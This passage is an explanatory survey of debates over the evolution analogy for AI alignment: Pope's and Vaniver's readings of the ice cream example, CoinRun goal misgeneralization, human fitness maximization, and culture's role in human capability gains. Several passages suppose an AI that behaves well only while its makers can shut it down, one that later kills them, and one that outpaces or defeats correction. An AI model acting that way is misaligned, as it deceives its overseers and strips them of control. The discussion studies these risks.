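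The ice cream example means different things in the two versions. If there was one training run, evolution trained people to pursue things like gazelle meat, and they pursued ice cream once they lived in a world with freezers. In that case, their behaviour in training completely failed to predict their behaviour afterwards. Yudkowsky's warning depends on something like this reading.

In Pope's version, ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so reward circuits that respond to those foods became common. When a modern child tries ice cream, these circuits fire and the child becomes more inclined to eat it again. Food companies notice that people will pay for such foods and make ones that trigger the circuits more strongly. Someone who watched the child's rewards could easily have predicted the outcome. The child was rewarded for eating ice cream and learned to eat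 it, as normally happens with rewards, so nothing misgeneralized.

Vaniver thought Yudkowsky would tell almost the same story, except where Pope said selection had favoured circuits that made people seek out more of "such food sources". Vaniver suspected that this phrase blurred the difference between good ancestral food and anything that tastes like it. Suppose *f* scores a food by how good it is for the eater, and *g* scores it by how much it tastes of sugar, fat and salt. For the foods our ancestors could get, *f* and *g* gave about the same ranking, so selection could not distinguish between them. Ice cream scores high on *g* but low on *f*, and the brain turned out to have something like *g*. Even an engineer who knew that *f* was the goal could have conveyed it only through examples, and these examples fit both functions about equally well.

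Pope answered that the ancestral foods were not training data, because people don't learn from their evolutionary history. In his view, a person's whole life is training, with no test at the end. He added that it doesn't matter what evolution "intended", since AI developers can choose both the data and the reward for each action on it, and evolution could choose neither.

Vaniver regarded selection over genes and learning within a lifetime as two kinds of training, and proposed a different analogy for language models, in which the long training run is like an evolutionary history of many lifetimes and the finished model's reading of a prompt is like the current lifetime. Pope had also argued that evolution was much stupider than human developers, had poorer tools, worked only through reward circuits, and made up for this with millions of generations of tiny changes. Vaniver replied that gradient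 descent also makes tiny changes over a huge number of steps, and that developers also train models to predict text because that is easy to score, although they want conversations and answers. Vaniver granted that evolution probably had fewer tools and certainly had less foresight.

No experiment could show which of these matches is right, because both describe the same events. But the problem with *f* and *g* remains under either description. Pope is correct that each brain starts learning afresh, but the reward circuit took shape under one diet and now operates, almost unchanged, under another, so one system did meet new conditions. How much this matters for AI depends on whether developers also rely on reward mechanisms that might fail in untested conditions.

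### "Don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions"

Pope drew that lesson from the ice cream example. If eating ice cream had brought no reward, the child wouldn't have learned to seek it out. He admitted that the advice is not easy to follow, since modern reinforcement learning often uses learned reward functions whose exact shape their creators don't know. For instance, a developer might train a second network to predict which answers people will approve of, then use its predictions as rewards. Pope complained that Yudkowsky seemed to want an entirely new paradigm for a problem that the ordinary theory of reinforcement learning can describe.

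Vaniver asked whether the proposal was to avoid misaligned AI simply by using the true reward function. Vaniver granted that the theory could explain the example, but wrote that a learner eating ice cream has no part that recognises the reward as a mistake and cancels it. Developers who can't foresee such mistakes, Vaniver argued, will build agents that make them. Pope answered that he was arguing only that the ice cream example doesn't illustrate a failure relevant to alignment, and wasn't proposing anything.

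In a later exchange, Vaniver agreed that a system that does what it is rewarded for has not failed to learn. The fault then lies with whoever chose the reward. Vaniver expected such faults by default, because developers would set up training that was simple instead of correct, or aim for general ability without noticing which undesirable abilities came with it.

Ricardo Meneghin objected that developers choose a mechanism for giving rewards, not the reward for each action. At some point the agent leaves its curated training data and acts in the world, where humans no longer control its rewards. He argued that this puts its developers in the same position as evolution. Another reader thought the agent didn't need to keep learning in the world. Its developers could log whatever surprised it, use the log to improve a simulator, and retrain the agent in batches, with rewards that reflected what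 they wanted.

That would give developers an advantage over evolution, which never relabeled a misplaced reward. They still couldn't choose every reward, because a training run contains too many actions for people to judge one at a time. Meneghin's distinction between the mechanism and the reward therefore holds even for an agent that stops learning on release, although the comparison with evolution is weaker because developers can make corrections.

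Logan Riggs suggested that an AI with a good core of human values could protect those values if it recognised which experiences would damage them. People avoid addictive drugs in this way, without a perfect reward function. Vaniver answered that the whole difficulty is finding the good core and knowing which experiences would erode it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *My Objections* asked what would happen if someone decided to reward an AI for bad actions. Pope's argument is about how hard alignment is for developers who want it, so it doesn't cover that case.

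The main limit on the rule comes from Pope's own distinction between behaviour that developers train directly and behaviour that arises in any other way. The second kind can arise when a system combines harmless pieces of behaviour into a harmful one, or learns an accidental regularity in its data. Liking ice cream is the first kind, which Pope thought made it a poor guide to most scenarios worth worrying about, where the AI behaves well during training and badly afterwards. Because the rule concerns rewards, it doesn't prevent those scenarios either.

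*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes such cases and gives several examples from deep learning. Even when the designers' specification is correct, a program can competently pursue a goal they didn't want, because that goal also led to good performance in training. A well-known case that came up in the later debate involves the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. They had never rewarded a bad action, but reaching the coin (*f*) and reaching the end (*g*) coincided in every training level.

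CoinRun supports Yudkowsky's general point better than ice cream does, because it involves a neural network trained by gradient descent and needs no analogy with evolution. But the program only ran to the wrong place in a game, and researchers can largely prevent this by varying the coin's position during training. AI developers therefore have a remedy that evolution lacked, provided they think of the right variation.

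There is also plenty of evidence on the other side. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolution argument, a character called Simplicia complains that her opponent won't allow "we train for X and get X" as a step in any alignment plan, although developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. Her complaint is reasonable and compatible with the CoinRun result. Training usually gives developers the behaviour they reward in the situations they include, but it doesn't settle which goal lies behind that behaviour when several would have earned the same rewards. We need experiments on networks to find out how often they learn the wrong goal, because a single species can't tell us much about that.

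### Do people really ignore genetic fitness?

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that people don't pursue genetic fitness. Soares kept meeting people who denied this, so he wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He asked readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of art and scenery with a module that served their fitness better through calculation. If they worried that potential mates would find them dull, they would be made more attractive to compensate. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. In a more extreme offer, they would die now and be replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Soares expected most people to find this abhorrent.

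Some readers thought the matter was more complicated. Shoshannah Tekofsky knew people, mostly women, who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind. Tekofsky thought that human drives had served fitness well until the environment changed too quickly, and that contraception would now favour people who want children for their own sake. Another commenter agreed about the long run but noted that such people are still a small minority.

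The other evidence from behaviour mostly favours Soares. Ben Pace pointed out that a woman could have her eggs removed and pay others to carry them, which might give her 50 to 100 children, and in extreme cases tens of thousands, but hardly anyone tries. TekhneMakre observed that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who cared about fitness would pay the banks. Martin Randall found that sperm banks accept only 1–10% of applicants and that customers pass over many of those accepted, so the payments are less decisive evidence than they seem.

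Rob Bensinger proposed a test to separate love of one's children from concern for fitness. If poorer and unhappier children went on to have more descendants, a parent who wanted only fitness would be strongly tempted to raise children that way and wouldn't be revolted by the idea. Tekofsky wrote a full rebuttal of Soares, then marked it as out of date; it is now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*. Tekofsky had counted people as optimizers if they did the best they could despite fear, ignorance and poor methods, but came to suspect that Soares meant something stricter, and by that stricter standard Soares is right.

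Soares distinguished this point from his more controversial claim that if an AI's goals included goodness in the way that human goals include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He argued that two goals may lead to the same actions under ordinary conditions but to different ones when a powerful system pursues one of them to an extreme. Parents love their children and usually pass on their genes, but few would stop loving a child who somehow moved from DNA to silicon.

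Alex Turner thought this reasoning proved too much. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee, at $40 a month, and asked whether they would become dangerously misaligned if either grew very powerful. The example shows that a difference in values need not lead to disaster. Whether it does depends on what the difference is, and human attitudes to genetic fitness don't show how an AI's values would differ from the intended ones. Turner also drew a more hopeful lesson from the human case. People do acquire human values, however complicated those are, so at least one kind of learning system can form them.

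### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell accepted that evolution hadn't produced people who calculate their genetic fitness, but didn't think it mattered. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he accused Soares of criticising one detail of a design while ignoring its score. Cannell measured the score roughly by the number of copies of a species' genes, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. Humans multiplied even though their brains gave them enormous power to do things other than reproduce.

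Cannell also said that failure would have meant a species becoming intelligent, losing interest in reproducing and dying out. If this were common, archaeologists might find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by ancestors of the elephant, but he knew of none. He conceded that nobody would be here to discuss the question if our own ancestors had failed this way, which is why he looked for traces of other species. But the absence of ruins is weak evidence, since other species may never have become intelligent enough to build anything.

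Critics replied that selection doesn't favour the number of copies. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. TekhneMakre gave an example of the difference. A gene called A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but every copy of it slightly reduces everyone's offspring. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries A, *s* the carriers' advantage, and *c* the damage done when everyone carries it. If the damage multiplies everybody's offspring by 1 − *cp*, the share of carriers in the next generation is:

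*p*(1 + *s*)(1 − *cp*) / [(1 + *sp*)(1 − *cp*)] = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*)

The damage doesn't slow A's spread, because it falls on everyone equally. If the advantage is 1% and the damage is 10%, A spreads until the whole species carries it. A population that would otherwise have held steady then shrinks by about 9% each generation. A gene that helped the species but slightly handicapped its own carriers would vanish. TekhneMakre conceded that selection comes closer to favouring sheer numbers while a species has room to grow, but this doesn't last.

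Cannell answered that a gene like A can destroy itself by being too successful, and that selection among larger groups works against such genes. He thought humans were a success by any reasonable measure. One critic objected that this defined the search's goal after seeing its result, and that no search could ever fail by that standard. The critics have the better account of how selection works within a species. But Cannell was asking whether powerful inner optimizers had wrecked what the outer one was building, and population size is relevant to that.

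One commenter tried to clear this up by separating four claims about a learning algorithm that rewards X:

- The trained system won't necessarily want X explicitly. The commenter thought everyone agreed, and that humans were an example.
- The trained system can't possibly want X explicitly. The commenter thought almost everyone rejected this, and that somewhere there is surely a person who knows what genetic fitness is and wants to maximise it.
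- If nobody makes a special effort to ensure alignment, the system will catastrophically fail to achieve X with some particular probability. This is where people disagree.
- If the system wants something closely related to X, it will end up achieving a lot of X. The commenter thought this depended on the details, and that it would often fail for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

The commenter guessed that Soares would put the probability at about 90% but no higher, and that other reasons took his overall probability of doom well above that. The commenter wouldn't give a figure without knowing the algorithm, but estimated perhaps 50% for the kind of AGI they personally expected, and thought evolution was too different from that kind of AGI to be useful evidence. The commenter was much more worried about AI than Pope, but held a similar view of the evolution analogy.

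Cannell disputed even the first claim. He thought a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was explicitly pursuing reproductive fitness, in whatever sense a Sumerian could. He found it pedantic to insist on the modern scientific concept. The commenter replied that this was about as close a match as anyone could hope for, and that the remaining question was whether it was close enough.

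Other critics argued that people might someday rewrite their genes or upload their minds to computers, and then human DNA would no longer matter. Cannell objected that a prediction isn't evidence, and that nobody can prove evolution failed by assuming a disaster that hasn't happened. He was right that the disaster can't be assumed, but one reader pointed out that developers who looked inside an AI and found it planning to kill them would have good evidence about its goals while they were still alive. Similarly, people who say they would leave their biological bodies at the first opportunity tell us something about human goals now.

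Cannell and one of his critics eventually found that they expected nearly the same future. The critic guessed that it would contain about 1% of what evolution would most "want", and called that a failure. Cannell called it a success because he required only that the score stay well above zero. He remarked that the richest people own only a tiny fraction of the greatest possible fortune, and nobody thinks they have failed at being rich. A reader of another post, *the evolution argument sucks*, similarly argued that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so whether to call that "aligned" is a matter of interpretation.

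The choice of standard matters for AI. An AI that gave human welfare the weight people give to genetic fitness might leave many humans alive, which would refute a prediction of extinction. It could also use most of its resources for purposes nobody shares, the loss that worried Soares.

### Did evolution have a target at all?

Another LessWrong essay questioned the assumption that Cannell shared with Soares, arguing that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection acts and isn't what selection aims at. Selection favours particular traits, which vary with the circumstances. Whether dark or pale moths do better depends on their surroundings, and some bacteria gain from making a toxin and its antidote while others gain from saving the energy. On this account, there was never a single goal for humans to depart from. People also still have most of the drives their ancestors had, including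 a wish for children, which suggests that goals survive new conditions fairly well.

A critic accepted nearly all the biology but still thought selection resembled reinforcement learning, especially when several agents learn together. A Go program that practises against copies of itself may find a tactic that wins against weak opponents, then stop being rewarded for it once the copies learn to defend against it. The rewarded tactics change, but winning still explains why they are rewarded, just as survival and reproduction explain the changing colour of moths. The essay's author replied that the Go program is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. Each comparison works at one level, since the favoured trait can reverse while its connection with reproduction stays the same.

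The critic also denied that the argument requires new drives, because an old drive can lead to new behaviour when conditions change. For almost all of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, suddenly by evolutionary standards, people eliminated smallpox, out of the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death they had always had. Similarly, an AI might have wanted tiny metal squiggles from the beginning, and pleased its makers only because they could turn it off. Once they couldn't, the same desire would lead it to kill them.

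In response, the author accepted that an AI's behaviour may depart from its training by some unknown amount when circumstances change, but rejected the stronger conclusion that human history gives good reason to expect a departure so large that the original goal becomes unrecognisable. People from the distant past might despise much of modern life, but they would understand why anyone wanted to cure a disease or be the first to reach the Moon. If AIs carried their goals into new conditions this way, we would generally be happy with the result. The squiggle example avoids this reply only by assuming that the AI had the wrong goal to begin with. The smallpox example shows how new behaviour can come from an old drive, but it is no evidence of which drives training will produce.

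A third commenter returned to the problem of *f* and *g*. A species that lives in the cold is selected for long fur, but also for fitness and for "long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat", since all three fit what has happened so far. Complexity has drawbacks, so the species will probably end up with something simple that fits. The commenter expected reinforcement learning on human values to produce the simplest thing that matches those values on the training data. This argument doesn't assume that evolution intended anything, so the essay's criticism doesn't apply to it. But it does require an account of what counts as simple for a neural network, which biology doesn't provide.

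A similar argument under Cannell's post was over whether evolution is reinforcement learning. One side quoted a standard textbook by Russell and Norvig, which defines the task of reinforcement learning as using observed rewards to learn the best policy or something close to it. By that definition, a genome could be the policy and fitness the reward. Cannell put evolution in a different family of methods, which try many candidates at once and can't work out which part of a candidate deserves the credit. Both sides agreed that evolution works very differently from any algorithm AI engineers are likely to use, so it mattered little whether it was called reinforcement learning.

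### Which disagreements are about facts?

Many of these disputes would continue even if everyone knew all the relevant biology. Pope and Vaniver disagreed about whether to call ancestral history "training", and so about whether to call people's liking for ice cream misgeneralization, but not about how people come to like it. Cannell and his critics chose different measures of success. Experiments can't settle such questions, but an engineer can avoid them by asking directly about neural networks.

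Some of the disagreements are factual. Pope assumed that an AI will have a usable concept of human values before its goals are fixed. Large language models clearly have the concept, but a system can have a concept without caring about it. People today understand genetic fitness and still use condoms. Pope explains this by saying that the concept of fitness came too late for selection to use, which predicts that an AI that has the concept of human values throughout training should do better. Payor predicts that gradient descent will leave an AI's goals so tangled up with the rest of its cognition that the concept won't help much. Researchers can test these predictions by checking what networks do when the intended goal and its substitutes call for different actions.

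Yudkowsky and Soares used the analogy again in their 2025 book. The human case is enough to show that a training target and a learned goal can differ, and CoinRun shows the same thing with fewer complications. But human desires provide very little evidence that the two will usually differ, and by enough to kill everyone. Pope was right about that, although his rule about rewards would not have prevented the CoinRun program from running past the coin.

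## Did culture cause the jump in human abilities, as Pope says?

Pope's April essay argues that AI training lacks whatever caused the jump in human abilities. This argument depends on his view that culture caused the jump in prehistory, and that no sudden improvement in people's brains was needed.

### A billion lessons, mostly lost at death

Pope says that in most species, each generation learns throughout its life, but everything it learned is lost when it dies. Only a slight change in which genes are common carries over, so the next generation starts learning from almost the same point as the last.

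Humans go through the same cycle, except that they teach their successors part of what they know. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which engineers train one neural network on the outputs of another. Adults have already sorted useful lessons from useless ones, so children learn from better material than raw experience would give them.

How much this matters depends on how much faster brains learn than genes change. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, meaning two small adjustments to what it has learned, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds:

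2 × 631 million ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Natural selection makes one update in that time. Pope then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture:

1.26 billion / 10,000 ≈ 126,000

Culture would therefore advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. In a later comment, Pope put the jump at a factor of about a billion. That is roughly the number of updates before discounting for what is lost, so it measures how much a generation learns rather than how fast culture grows.

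The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thought this was generous to evolution, since the brain probably has the better learning method. But nobody has measured the ratio between the two, and the answer is directly proportional to it. If a brain update were worth a thousandth of a generation of selection, culture would be only 126 times as fast. An update could well be worth much less than Pope assumed, because a child uses a huge number of them to learn to see, walk and talk, as every earlier generation did, and this adds nothing new to culture. The one part in 10,000 may be meant to allow for this, but it is also a guess. The arithmetic shows that culture could easily be much faster than genetic change, but it doesn't give a reliable figure.

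*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) provides some direct evidence about speed. It compares 573 rates of change in human artefacts, such as the length of spear points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Both kinds of change look faster when measured over shorter periods, so the comparison has to use periods of equal length. Over one year, artefacts typically changed by 2.2% and bodies by 1.4%. Over 1,000 years, the figures were about 42% and 6%. On Perreault's logarithmic scale, artefacts changed 1.5 times as fast as bodies over one year and 5.7 times as fast over 1,000 years.

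These ratios are far below 100,000, but they don't refute Pope. A spear point becomes useless if it gets too long, and its length tells us little about how much its maker knew. Many of the animals also had much shorter generations than humans. Perreault's results support Pope on the direction of the difference but don't establish its size.

### Other animals pass things on too

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, called Pope's account of evolution something between "speculative" and "wrong". He argued this in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the LessWrong version of the response to Pope that followed the prize.

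Kulveit objected mainly to Pope's statement that animals can pass information to the next generation only through genes. Many animals teach their young or let the young copy them. Mothers also pass on microbes and hormones, and conditions in the womb affect the offspring. Beavers leave dams behind, and some animals inherit epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes that affect how strongly genes act.

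Kulveit argued that passing on what you have learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved many times. Pope had described an enormous unused opportunity that humans were the first to exploit, but Kulveit found it suspicious that so many other species had the means to exploit it and none had. In an earlier comment under Pope's essay, he argued that if passing on learning were all it took, every species whose young learn a lot from their parents should have built a civilisation.

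Kulveit's most specific evidence was mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, and Kulveit took them to be a high-capacity channel for copying parents. This evidence is weaker than the rest of his case, because mirror neurons show that a monkey's brain connects actions it sees with actions it performs, but not how much the monkey learns that way. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that copying an action doesn't teach anyone why it works, and thought Pope could fix his statement by saying that animals don't improve on what they inherit from one generation to the next.

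Kulveit didn't deny that culture mattered, but he thought nobody knew what had started it. Perhaps our ancestors already passed on as much as was worth the effort, until something else made learning from others more valuable and they began to pass on more. One candidate is cultural evolution, in which ideas and practices spread from brain to brain, compete, and outlive the people who hold them. That process could have led to fire, language and trade, each of which brought large benefits. Kulveit's earlier comment listed other candidates, including an arms race in manipulating other people, the demands of life in large groups, and selection against aggression, which would have made humans something like a domesticated species.

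To show why the cause matters, he also imagined that anyone who repeated a particular 128-bit string could cast a spell that raised their fitness by 50%. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits without having found that string. Once somebody found it, our ancestors' fortunes would change suddenly, even though nobody had become better at passing things on.

### Are the animals' channels full?

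Pope had already answered the objection about animals in the comments on his essay. He argued that their channels are roughly saturated, so each generation passes on about as much as the one before. Suppose genes add an amount *g* of useful information per generation. After *n* generations, a species has:

- *gn* with genes alone
- *gn* + *C* with genes and a saturated channel
- *gn* + *cn* with genes and a culture that keeps growing

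The constant *C* makes every generation better off, but the species still improves only at the rate *g*, so animals can learn a great deal from their parents without the species ever making a jump in abilities. In the last case, the species improves at the rate *g* + *c*, and *c* can be very large because brains learn so quickly.

This is a good answer to why other species have no civilisation. It means giving up the claim that genes are the only way to pass anything on, but the argument does not need that claim. Another commenter had independently reached a similar view, writing that what matters is whether each generation passes on more than the last.

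Kulveit replied that animals don't seem to use the full capacity of their channels for passing on information. He thought they could pass on more, but don't because the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits. Two commenters suggested possible reasons. One said that culture becomes useful only after it has built up for generations, and selection doesn't favour traits whose benefits come so late. The other said that lions can teach hunting only by hunting, which limits what they can teach, while humans can tell stories about fighting lions without fighting any.

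Jacob Cannell, who defended the view that evolution had succeeded with humans, thought symbolic language explained the jump. Without it, he argued, none of the channels on Kulveit's list can carry much general knowledge of the world, and civilisation requires people to pass on enough new knowledge to outweigh what is lost when they die. Kulveit thought this proved his own point, because language is more like new software than like more data. He compared it to adding a modem at each end of a telephone wire, which could always carry much more than voice calls. He added that people have taught sign language to apes, whose brains evolved without it.

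A simple model helps to show what they disagreed about. Let *K* be what a generation knows. It passes on a fraction *r* of this. The next generation adds a fixed amount *a* from its own experience, and a further amount *bK* that it can discover only by building on earlier knowledge. Then:

*K*(next generation) = (*r* + *b*)*K* + *a*

If *r* + *b* is less than 1, knowledge levels off at *a* / (1 − *r* − *b*). With *a* = 1 and *r* + *b* = 0.98, it never gets above 50. With *r* + *b* = 1.02, it reaches about a million after 500 generations, or 10,000 years. A very small change in *r* + *b* can therefore make knowledge grow exponentially instead of levelling off. In this model, Cannell's threshold is *r* + *b* = 1.

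We can't tell from saturation which of the two numbers rose. Pope emphasised *r*, the ability to pass knowledge on. Kulveit's software could have raised either number. A commenter on Pope's essay thought the human jump had depended heavily on both inventing useful knowledge and transmitting it.

When Kulveit's full response appeared, Pope wrote that he didn't want to spend more time arguing about the essay, and pasted in their earlier exchanges. In one, on Twitter, Kulveit had suggested updating Pope's story to say that some accumulation of learning is common among animals, but only humans have crossed a threshold beyond which it grows explosively, and that the cause and size of the threshold are unexplained. Pope answered that he had never set out to explain why humans in particular were exceptional. He wanted to connect the speed of human progress with the fact that brains learn much faster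 than evolution does. He said humans had gone through a "data-driven singularity", in which each generation learned from more and better data than the last. He accepted that other things must have mattered, such as a favourable environment, paying attention to other members of the species, and not living entirely in water. His argument only required the wasted learning to be necessary for the jump, not sufficient.

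Kulveit complained that this version was easier to defend because it was vaguer, and asked whether the energy stored in wood would also count as an unused resource. The complaint is fair. Pope had written in the essay that once you know about evolution's waste, he didn't think there was "anything else to explain here", but by the end of the exchange he had accepted that quite a lot more needed explaining.

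### What biologists have found since

Research supports Kulveit's claim that animals pass on learned behaviour, with better examples than he gave. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) lists several traditions that have changed over time. Savannah sparrows and humpback whales have changed their songs over decades. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream and wiping off the sand. Within ten years, macaques were washing their potatoes in seawater between bites, possibly for the flavour. By the 1980s some were digging pools in secluded places, where thieves wouldn't see them.

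There is also some evidence that animal cultures improve as well as change. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes research on bighorn sheep that people had moved to new areas. A population that had lived in its area for more than 200 years migrated twice as efficiently as populations that had lived in theirs for 35 years or less. The older population had gone through more rounds of finding better routes and learning them from one another.

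A common test of cumulative culture is whether individuals acquire behaviour they couldn't have invented alone. The bumblebees passed it, as that paper's title indicates. Chimpanzees also passed it, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024). These experiments show that animals can learn such behaviour from others, but not that they then improve it.

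The sheep are a problem for Pope if saturation means that animal traditions never improve, but not much of one if it means that improvement eventually stops, since there is presumably a best route through any landscape. Chimpanzees are a better example for him. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), they have been learning to use tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions, and still have nothing like human technology.

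Biologists who study the difference between animal and human culture often describe it in terms close to Pope's. *The transition from animal to human culture* (2023) holds that animal traditions may spread and persist but generally don't improve, while human culture can expand seemingly without limit. It also treats this difference as the thing that needs explaining, which was Kulveit's complaint. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (2023) gives a partial answer that favours Pope, which is that other animals seldom seem to pass on complex skills faithfully.

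Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, disagree with that answer. They compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and the effects of parents on offspring, which cover much of Kulveit's list. They concluded that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain why human culture is so powerful. After considering seven other explanations, they chose its open-endedness. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains that animal cultures affect only a few crucial behaviours, such as courtship and feeding, whereas human cultures cover a huge and growing range, from clothing to storytelling.

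This conclusion partly supports both sides. Open-endedness fits Pope's contrast between a constant advantage and a growing one, because a culture limited to a few behaviours will stop growing once those behaviours are about as good as they can get. It fits his explanation less well, because if animals can already copy faithfully and accumulate improvements, humans didn't surpass them just by losing less knowledge when each generation died. Humans could also learn and pass on new kinds of things, which is closer to Kulveit's idea of new software.

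Researchers have not settled whether culture caused the jump. *Efficiency fosters cumulative culture across species* notes that they have repeatedly redefined cumulative culture over three decades and left its criteria ambiguous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that whether cumulative culture is unique to humans is still debated.

### Did brains change as well?

Pope also claimed that the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly throughout, and that the jump came only when culture let their learning accumulate. A commenter, X4vier, supported him by citing Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that four-year-old children did no better than chimpanzees of the same age on a broad range of mental tests, except where they could solve the task by imitation. The Conversation describes a similar result from a team led by the psychologist Michael Tomasello,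 which tested 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans and found that the children did better only at social learning.

These results are good evidence that people today owe much of their advantage to learning from one another, but weaker evidence about how that advantage began. Kulveit pointed out that human biology has been adapting to culture for roughly ten thousand generations, so children's talent for imitation may be a result of culture rather than its original cause.

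Another commenter asked what level of ability a species would eventually reach if it could pass everything it learned to its young. Meerkats with all their ancestors' knowledge would probably live like ordinary meerkats, but be perhaps 30% better at it. The commenter called this level the knowledge ceiling, and saw no reason to assume that it had risen smoothly as our ancestors evolved. If it rose sharply at some point, a change in brains was part of the jump after all. Morgan and Feldman give this objection some support by proposing that open-endedness has a basis in human cognition. But a cognitive difference could have developed gradually, and Pope's argument requires only that it did.

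The timing of the jump is hard to explain with a single cause. Our species is about 300,000 years old. One commenter argued that its technology was at first only moderately better than that of other human species, and that the big change came with farming, about 12,000 years ago. Farming then began independently in six parts of the world. The commenter suspected that brains had become better organised in the meantime, in ways that fossil skulls don't show. Another reader asked why Pope's mechanism, if it explained the first modern human behaviour, would produce a second surge so much later.

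Culture may be able to produce such surges by itself. *Game-Changing Innovations* (2016) presents a mathematical model in which some inventions change the conditions for further invention, for example by allowing the population to grow. Depending on its parameters, the model produces either steady progress or sudden jumps, with no change in anyone's biology. The paper also warns that gaps in the archaeological record can make gradual change look sudden. This helps Pope, because a burst of new technology then doesn't prove that brains changed. But in the model, culture can jump again long after people have begun passing on what they know, which removing a single bottleneck would not explain.

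## If AI lacks that cause, does evolution tell us anything about AI progress?

Pope argued that human abilities jumped because culture let each generation keep some of what earlier ones had learned. If we understand the mechanism behind that jump, he wrote, and it doesn't apply to AI development, then there is no reason to mention evolution at all when predicting how fast AI will develop. He rejected evolution as evidence for a sharp left turn, and even as an illustration of how one might happen.

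Some of Pope's critics doubted that culture was the whole explanation. Others asked whether AI development might produce something similar, and whether his conclusion would follow even if it didn't.

### The exploding cars

Pope illustrated his conclusion with a story about engineers trying to build reliable cars. Their prototypes can't yet carry as much as one strong person can, although physics seems to allow far more. Someone warns that larger versions will tend to burst into flames. No prototype has done this, but an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., made cars that sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps.

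Pope argues that other car makers can learn practically nothing from this. The clowns weren't cutting corners to raise profits or naively underestimating a hard problem, and there is no general tendency for cars to explode, whoever builds them. Studying EVO-Inc. could even lead engineers to take the wrong precautions. After seeing its crash data, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels to stop supersonic fragments, which would do nothing to keep the fuel tank from catching fire.

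The story is persuasive partly because its engineers can take off a hubcap and look at the landmine, but nobody can inspect prehistory that way. If the engineers had only a good theory that landmines were to blame, it would be sensible to keep worrying about other possible causes of the explosions.

### What would an AI developer have to copy?

Pope listed what a developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn from the same mechanism as the human one:

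- deliberately create an inner optimizer whose objective makes no mention of human values
- give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer optimizer
- let it run with no supervision or intervention from the outer optimizer

Each condition describes evolution. Brains learn from prediction and reward, neither of which refers to genetic fitness. The billion is Pope's estimate of how many updates a brain makes per generation. Evolution doesn't step in when someone is learning things that won't lead to more descendants. Pope compared building AI this way to using landmines as hubcaps. He thought it was a terrible plan even for a developer who cared only about capability, because splitting resources so unevenly is very inefficient.

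Pope used "inner optimizer" to mean the brain's learning rule, which changes the connections between neurons. At least two critics instead took him to mean the intelligence that results from that rule, and some of their objections depend on that reading.

Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another. In one method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. A later paper reported about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process. Pope concluded that a gap of several orders of magnitude between the inner and outer processes was implausible, because developers have better ways to use that computing power.

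His argument is easier to follow as a ratio. Let *K* be the learning that a process keeps and *D* the learning that it throws away. If someone suddenly found a way to keep everything, progress would speed up by a factor of:

1 + *D*/*K*

By Pope's figures, *D*/*K* was around a billion for our ancestors. For GPT-4, he doubted that OpenAI had used as much compute in total on tuning the design and the training process as on the final training run. If he was right, *D*/*K* is less than 1, and keeping everything would less than double the pace. Older models wouldn't add much, because each generation uses so much more compute than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier ones together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + …).

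This is a strong argument against a hidden store of wasted compute. It assumes that each unit of compute produces about as much learning as any other, so it can't rule out a jump from a much better way of learning.

One commenter thought the conditions were stricter than necessary, because an inner process could cause trouble under supervision if it moved too fast for corrections to come in time, or if it behaved in ways that made them ineffective. The commenter also thought that a model learns much faster from text in its prompt than through gradient descent. Pope replied that the two kinds of learning are probably comparable to within a factor of ten. He doubted that learning from a prompt could take a model far into new domains, since it doesn't change the weights. He added that developers can check on a system and intervene whenever they want. But that only helps if they can recognise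 what needs correcting, and in the commenter's second case the system prevents them from doing so.

Another reader complained that the sharp left turn Pope had refuted was not the one Soares described. Pope had described the turn in terms of gradient descent, which Soares's post never mentions. In this reader's view, Soares expected the turn once AIs reached roughly human ability, however they got there, because they could then reflect, deceive, and have original ideas. Pope answered that Soares was clearly writing about current training methods, and that much of the April essay dealt with abilities gained in other ways.

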